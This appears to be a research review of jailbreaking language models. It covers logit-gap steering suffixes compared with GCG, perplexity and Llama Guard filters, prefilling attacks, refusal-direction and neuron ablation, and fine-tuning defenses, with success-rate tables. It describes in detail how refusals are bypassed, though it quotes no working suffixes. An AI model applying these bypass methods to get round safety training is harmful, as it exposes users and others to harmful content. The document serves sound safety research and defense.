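On Mistral-7B, whose model family wasn't used in the search, six of the suffixes together succeeded on 92.7% of AdvBench requests. The opener alone succeeded on 51.7%, and three GCG suffixes together succeeded on 79.0%. Comparing six tries with three favors Li and Liu's method, but pairs of their suffixes, each pair drawn from a single source family, still reached 77.7% to 85.0%. The method therefore does at least about as well as GCG here with fewer tries.

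The result on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is weaker. The best suffix, one found on Qwen, succeeded on 50.4% of requests, compared with 41.5% for the opener alone. Under stricter judging instructions, the figures were 35.6% and 29.6%. Suffixes from Llama and Gemma did worse than the opener, at 13.1% and 16.3%, so the extra text can lower the success rate on this model. Unit 42 had claimed a success rate above 75% on the same model in its post, but it didn't say how many suffixes it counted or how it judged the replies, so the paper's later figure is the better one to use.

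Li and Liu also sent a pool of their suffixes to four models through chat interfaces that gave them no access to logits.

| Model | Opener alone | Pool of suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.3% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The difference is statistically significant for the first three but not for Claude Haiku 4.5 (*p* = 0.17), the only closed-weight model of the four. The comparison also repeats the first version's flaw of comparing a pool of suffixes with a single opener, so some of each gain may come from the extra tries. The attack succeeded on only 26.3% of requests to Llama-3.3-70B, which is surprising because the ensemble succeeded on 83.3% with Llama-3.1-70B, a model of the same size from the same developer. The newer model may refuse more firmly, or the interface may have changed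 the outcome.

Searching directly on a commercial model would be harder than on an open one, because some interfaces show only the highest-scoring tokens at each step. When Li and Liu imposed a similar limit on their search, the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.5% to 36.5%. It fell to 24.5% when the candidates also had to come from the visible tokens.

### Two kinds of filter

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a perplexity filter rejects inputs that score too high. Jain and colleagues tested such filters in 2023. They work well against GCG, whose suffixes usually look like gibberish. In Li and Liu's trial, such a filter cut the GCG ensemble's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0% but only lowered their own ensemble's from 76.9% to 76.0%, since most of their suffixes read like ordinary text. However, the filter was loose enough to let through strings of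 random characters, and the random-text ensemble still succeeded 52.7% of the time, so passing the filter is weak evidence of stealth.

Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels the model's reply safe or unsafe, so it makes no difference how natural the suffix looks. It cut the success rate of logit-gap steering from 76.9% to 17.5%, of GCG from 64.7% to 8.5% and of random text from 54.4% to 6.1%. It blocked between 52% and 56% of all replies for each attack method. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that each of the two defenses catches only one style of suffix, though the conclusion is true of the perplexity filter.

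The remaining 17.5% is hard to interpret. On Qwen2.5-72B, the filter only reduced success from 37.9% to 30.4%. Li and Liu suggest that their suffixes draw out subtler harmful content there, which the classifier misses. But the topic check is lenient, so Llama Guard may instead have passed many of these replies because they were harmless. A person would have to read the replies to tell which explanation is right.

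## Interventions inside models and the case that refusal is shallow

People who call refusal "shallow" can mean three different things:

- **Timing.** The model settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply, and little restrains it after that.
- **Margin.** Refusal beats compliance by only a small amount at the deciding step.
- **Location.** Refusal depends on a small part of the network.

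Refusal can be shallow in one sense and not in the others. For example, if a model had a very wide gap at the first token and no safeguard after it, its refusal would be shallow in timing but not in margin. The logit gap measures margin, while most of the other research concerns timing or location.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made the claim about timing. They call alignment shallow if training changes a base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. For a harmful answer to some request,

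P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Training can make the product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary use, but if its reply starts with that token, it will continue to the end.

They found several signs of this in models from 2023 and 2024. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a refusal opening is almost enough to make a model without safety training look safe. They also compared the next-token probabilities of aligned and base models throughout prewritten harmful answers, and found that these differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

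The most direct test was to start the aligned model's reply with part of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat then produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five such tokens and in 57.0% after forty. Even after forty tokens, 43% of the replies didn't count as harmful, so some resistance probably remained beyond the opening, which limits the claim that refusal is shallow.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of refusal to the training data, because people don't write example replies that begin to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for continuing a harmful opening, because it almost never produces one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to models keeping their output consistent with the text so far, and argues that this also creates weak points later in the reply.

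Qi and colleagues proposed adding the missing examples to training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, paired with replies that often start with part of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
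| Reply started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy worked best against the attack that its training examples imitate. It worked less well against GCG, possibly because GCG's suffix stays in the input while the model writes the whole reply, so it may weaken a later refusal as well as the first one.

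Fine-tuning can also undo refusal, and here too the first few tokens matter most. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful-reply rate of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a separate experiment, penalizing changes to token probabilities, mainly those of the first five tokens, held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained on recovery examples remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

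Later work supports the view that refusal is shallow because of how developers train models, and that they can change this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, the staged method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged across models, though the standard method still had some effect there.

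Evidence also suggests that models still detect harm after they have started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless content much more clearly than those at the reply's ordinary tokens, and the separation is clearer the later in the reply the marker is inserted.

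### Reasoning models that lose a refusal late

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, a separate project from logit-gap steering, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal through that thinking. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the chance of a refusal from the model's activations at one token. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate climbed, stayed high through most of the thinking and dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

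This finding is about timing, but the deciding moment comes after the first token of the output. A logit gap measured where the thinking begins could therefore miss the drop.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high estimates as an intention to refuse, but the probe doesn't quite establish that. Its refusal examples came from AdvBench and its compliance examples from ordinary chat, so it may partly detect that a request is harmful. A model can represent a request as harmful without being about to refuse it.

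They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%. This is evidence about location, although these heads work against refusal, so the model refuses more without them. Disabling many more could make the output incoherent.

Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they took the 700 (about 1.7%) with the largest drop and used them to fine-tune two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Attack success fell from 19–38% to 3–6%, compared with 1–2.5% when they trained on all 40,000 examples. The small set therefore left two to six times as many successful attacks as the full set, depending on the model and test, though they call the results comparable. It also lowered scores on a test of general reasoning by less.

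### The refusal direction

At each token, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged these points over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

refusal direction = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

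They tested this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

This makes refusal shallow in location, in the sense that contributions to it pass through a narrow channel, which one intervention can block. Those contributions can still come from many heads and neurons in many layers.

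Removing the direction affects some models less than others, and Llama 2 still refuses some requests without it. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without the developer's default instructions, which contain safety guidelines, but to only 22.6% with them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The default instructions gave Qwen 7B no such protection (74.8% without them and 79.2% with them).

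*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and similar requests.

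Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Li and Liu used the refusal direction to check whether closing the logit gap changes anything deeper than the scores of a few words. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of their suffixes reduced the activations' component along the direction by 1.96 on average, about 2.5 times the 0.77 reduction from random text. They then compared attack success with the direction removed and with the suffix added.

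| Condition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 2% | 0% |
| Direction removed, no suffix | 11% | 60% |
| Suffix added, direction intact | 25% | 52% |

On the 7B model, removing the direction has a slightly larger effect than adding the suffix. But the 2.5-fold shift comes from the 0.5B model, where removing the direction has little effect and the suffix succeeds more than twice as often. Li and Liu reasonably infer that the suffix also pushes the model toward an affirmative reply. They conclude more broadly that gap closure acts on a representation that "causally gates refusal". The results support a causal role for the direction on the 7B model, but they don't show that the suffix works by shifting it. Showing that would require adding the suffix while holding the activations fixed along that direction.

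### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for individual neurons responsible for the logit gap. Two of them also developed logit-gap steering, and all three list Palo Alto Networks as their affiliation. They identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Disabling these 50 reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 56.6% on 200 HarmBench requests, while disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

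With the neurons disabled, the model still refused most of the harmful requests, although by the margin measure it appeared to have lost most of its safety. The form of the reply changed on 80% of the 520 AdvBench requests, but only three replies clearly complied, and all three included disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 96 replies were unclear or hedged, so three is a minimum, but counting all 96 as compliance would raise the rate to only 19%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the form of a refusal, not whether the model refuses.

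Another result in the paper seems to contradict this. Of 14 prompts the model originally refused, 12 "flipped" to compliance when the researchers disabled the same number of neurons. That test examined only the first 60 tokens and may have counted any reply without a stock refusal, even a warning, as compliance. The larger test is more informative because it separates warnings from harmful answers. Still, disabling 1,000 neurons flipped all 14 prompts and reversed the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model's deepest layer of safety as "indestructible".

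The arrangement also varies between models. Disabling 50 neurons cut the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but did not reduce it in Gemma-2-9B. A small set of neurons therefore controls the usual refusal wording in some models, but this does not show that 50 neurons account for a model's safety.

### How training shapes the refusal circuit

Some of this variation comes from training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, in three ways: on example replies, on replies preceded by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and on pairs of better and worse replies. They then measured how much individual attention heads and layers contributed to refusal.

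| Training of Gemma-2-9B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Example replies | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Replies with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Pairs of replies | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Training on example replies and training on pairs both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components that the researchers tested. But on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in several disguises, attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time after training on example replies and never after training on pairs. Training with reasoning spread refusal less evenly, and attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time. So, at least in this model, how evenly refusal is spread doesn't by itself determine how easy the model is to attack.

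Nguyen and colleagues describe a "trilemma" in which none of the three methods produced refusal that was at once spread out, separate from general ability and correctable by small edits. They tested only these methods, at one model size, so the result doesn't prove that the goals conflict. The comparison is also less controlled than they suggest, since they describe the data as matched, but training on pairs used 11,179 prompts and the other two methods used 20,000.

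### From a closable gap to shallow refusal

One simple argument from logit-gap steering is that refusal is a thin barrier at the first token, with no later safeguard. A short suffix can close the logit gap, and the model then complies. If a safeguard operated later in the reply, the argument goes, the model wouldn't keep complying.

There is good evidence that a suffix can close the gap on the three small models where Li and Liu measured the remaining gap. The evidence on larger models is indirect because it consists of attack success rates. For most requests to Qwen2.5-72B, none of the eight suffixes worked.

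The link between the gap and compliance is looser. The experiment on 50 neurons removed more than half of the gap without making the model helpful to an attacker. The gap was still open, so this result doesn't contradict the claim about closed gaps, but it does show that the gap partly measures how strongly the model favors a stock opening. A model can decline with a warning whose first word is on neither token list, and the gap doesn't measure that kind of refusal.

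The weakest step in the argument is inferring from compliance that no later safeguard exists, because a measurement at the first token can't show what would happen at the fiftieth. Li and Liu do have indirect evidence, since many replies stayed compliant and on topic, and a strong later safeguard should often have interrupted them. However, their topic check was lenient, and the suffix stayed in the input throughout, so it could have been suppressing later refusals too.

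Qi and colleagues' experiment with supplied openings is better evidence on this point because it needs no suffix. It found some resistance after the opening, but not much. Together with the signs that models still detect harm mid-reply, this suggests that standard training mainly lacks examples that teach models to act on it after they start answering.

### Whether training can repair the weakness

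Unit 42 claims in its post that attackers "can, and will" get past a model's internal guardrails. Li and Liu tested that claim in a later paper. They fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse requests carrying four of their phrase-based suffixes, and mixed harmless examples into the training data. They then tried four held-out suffixes of the other type and ran a new search on the fine-tuned models.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
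| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with suffixes used in training | 88% → 32% | 88% → 0% |
| Success with held-out suffixes | 83% → 63.8% | 30.5% → 1.5% |
| Success after a new search | 56.2% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% → 8% | 0% → 1.7% |

The small model fits Unit 42's claim. Training didn't fully block even the suffixes used in training, and a new search broke the model again. Internal training was enough to protect the 7B model against this attack. The repair also worked against suffixes of a different type, the new search found nothing that worked, and the model refused few additional harmless requests.

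It isn't clear why the outcomes differ. The larger model may have learned a more general rule, but the held-out suffixes were also much less effective on it to begin with. Because Li and Liu's suffixes normally end in the same affirmative opener, the model may also have learned to refuse harmful requests that end that way. Testing the repaired model with other openers, or with suffixes from GCG, would help settle this.

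Li and Liu tried one training setup and one search budget, and they say the result does not guarantee protection against stronger attackers. Someone who can download the model can also attack it without a suffix. Qi and colleagues' recovery training likewise made suffix attacks less effective but left the model open to harmful fine-tuning, and no training against suffixes stops someone from removing the refusal direction. Unit 42's "can, and will" is therefore better supported for attackers who control the model's weights than for those who can only prompt it.
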